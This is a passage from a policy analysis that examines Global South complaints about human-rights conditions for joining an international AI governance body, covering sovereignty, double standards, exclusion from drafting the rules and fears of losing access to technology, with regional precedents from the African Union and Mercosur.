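Governments and scholars in the Global South make several distinct complaints. Some say that outsiders have no right to judge how a state is governed. Others accept judgment but object to double standards, or to rules that other countries wrote without them. Some also worry that conditions delay poorer countries' access to technology. A government may hold only one of these views, and a concession that addresses one complaint may not address the others.

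The sovereignty complaint has a long history. At its Jakarta summit in 1992, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, declared that no country should impose conditions on others or dictate its idea of democracy and human rights to them. A year later, Asian governments meeting in Bangkok opposed making development aid conditional on human rights. In a July 2025 statement on AI, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Iran, defended each country's right to make its own rules and called for the UN to be at the centre of global governance. China repeated the argument in its July 2026 paper on digital sovereignty.

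Yet many of these governments have accepted political criteria from their neighbours. Article 30 of the African Union's founding act of 2000 bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from taking part in the Union's activities. The Union has suspended Madagascar, Mali, Sudan and Niger, among others, after coups. Its human-rights commission also had a team investigating in Burundi from 7 to 13 December 2015, the week the Brussels consultations opened, according to the African Union's *Communique* (2016).

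Mercosur's members adopted a democracy clause in the Ushuaia Protocol of 1998, two years after they helped stop an attempted coup in Paraguay. The clause makes working democratic institutions a condition of integration and lets members suspend a state where democracy has broken down. They used it to suspend Venezuela in 2017.

African and Asian governments also led the campaign to exclude apartheid South Africa from international bodies, and they did not accept its claim that racial policy was an internal matter. So the complaint about sovereignty is often an objection to who does the judging. That is not true of every government. Brazil and South Africa are democracies that are subject to regional clauses, while Iran, which joined the same BRICS statement, would reject a political criterion whoever set it.

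People living under repressive governments may also want outsiders to impose conditions on those governments. The Burundian groups asked the EU to keep its sanctions on individual officials and to press for the release of prisoners. Exiles can't speak for everyone at home, but their colleagues in Burundi risked arrest for attending a meeting. ECDPM's *Political Dialogue on Human Rights* advises the EU to work gradually and to ally with people inside the country who want change, because pressure without them may achieve little.

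The regional clauses are of limited use to an AI body because they deal mainly with coups and breaches of constitutions. A government that accepted one would not thereby have agreed to any limit on facial recognition.

### Double standards closer to home

In their Bangkok declaration, the Asian governments also called for human rights to be applied without double standards. Makau Mutua, a Kenyan-born legal scholar, went further in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001), arguing that human-rights campaigns too often cast non-Western states as savages, their people as victims and Westerners as rescuers. He wanted to keep human rights but have other cultures help rebuild them.

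Regional organisations are selective too. The African Union did not suspend Chad in 2021, when the army installed the late president's son in breach of the constitution. In 2012 the other members of Mercosur suspended Paraguay after its congress removed the president in a trial lasting about a day. During the suspension, they admitted Venezuela, whose entry the Paraguayan senate had been blocking.

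Such cases suggest that selectivity is not peculiar to Europe. They don't excuse it, and an AI body that admitted Saudi Arabia while lecturing Ethiopia would deserve the criticism. But the remedy for double standards is to apply the rule evenly, and to drop it only if nobody can. Under Article 96, the side that makes the complaint also judges whether the answer is good enough. The drafters of an AI body's rules could make even treatment more likely by having a panel from several regions decide whether a member had broken them.

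### Who writes the rules

The complaint about participation has the clearest numerical support. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body of 39 experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, looked at seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, GPAI, the Council of Europe's convention and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of them. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had taken part in all seven.

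The contrast is partly a result of the sample, since one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement that only G7 countries could join in full. The count also leaves out UN texts such as UNESCO's recommendation, which every UNESCO member adopted, and it is now two years old. Some of the missing countries have since joined WAICO, which appeals to developing countries partly by offering them a founding seat.

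Still, the finding matters for anyone who wants a human-rights criterion. None of the non-member countries that helped to draft the Council of Europe's AI convention was in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. An African democracy such as Ghana or Botswana could agree with the whole text and still resent having to ask for an invitation to join. B. S. Chimni, an Indian international lawyer, argued in a 2004 article that international institutions take decisions away from poor states while serving mainly the powerful. Drafters of an AI charter could answer this complaint by including such countries from the start, without weakening the criterion. The criterion might even become stronger, since governments that buy surveillance systems from abroad have their own reasons to want limits on what foreign suppliers may do with the data.

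### Access to technology

A government that has no objection to human rights may still fear that conditions will leave its country behind. At a 2023 summit in Havana, the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, joined China in condemning technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) make a similar complaint about AI in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, criticising export controls and "technological blockades" and arguing that these reduce countries' willingness to cooperate on safety. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and Chinese institutions did most of the writing, so the report's criticism of chip controls is unsurprising. But the worry extends well beyond China, since a chip restriction would hurt a hospital in Nairobi as much as it would a police force.

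Drafters can limit that damage by restricting particular uses, as the EU tried to do in Burundi by paying for health care through other organisations. Chips are harder to restrict this way because a government can seize them or move them to other work, so the agency would need to check where they are and who is using them. Freely available Chinese models also weaken the threat to withhold technology.

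Dropping political and human-rights criteria would not end the complaints. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no democracy test, but Indian governments have always refused to sign it because it favours the five recognised nuclear powers. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Supplier countries restricted India's access to nuclear technology after its first nuclear test in 1974 and lifted the main restrictions only in 2008, although India was a democracy for nearly all of that time. A technical agreement on AI that gave the United States and China a veto over inspections, as MIRI's draft does, would invite the same objection from India, and probably from Brazil and South Africa.
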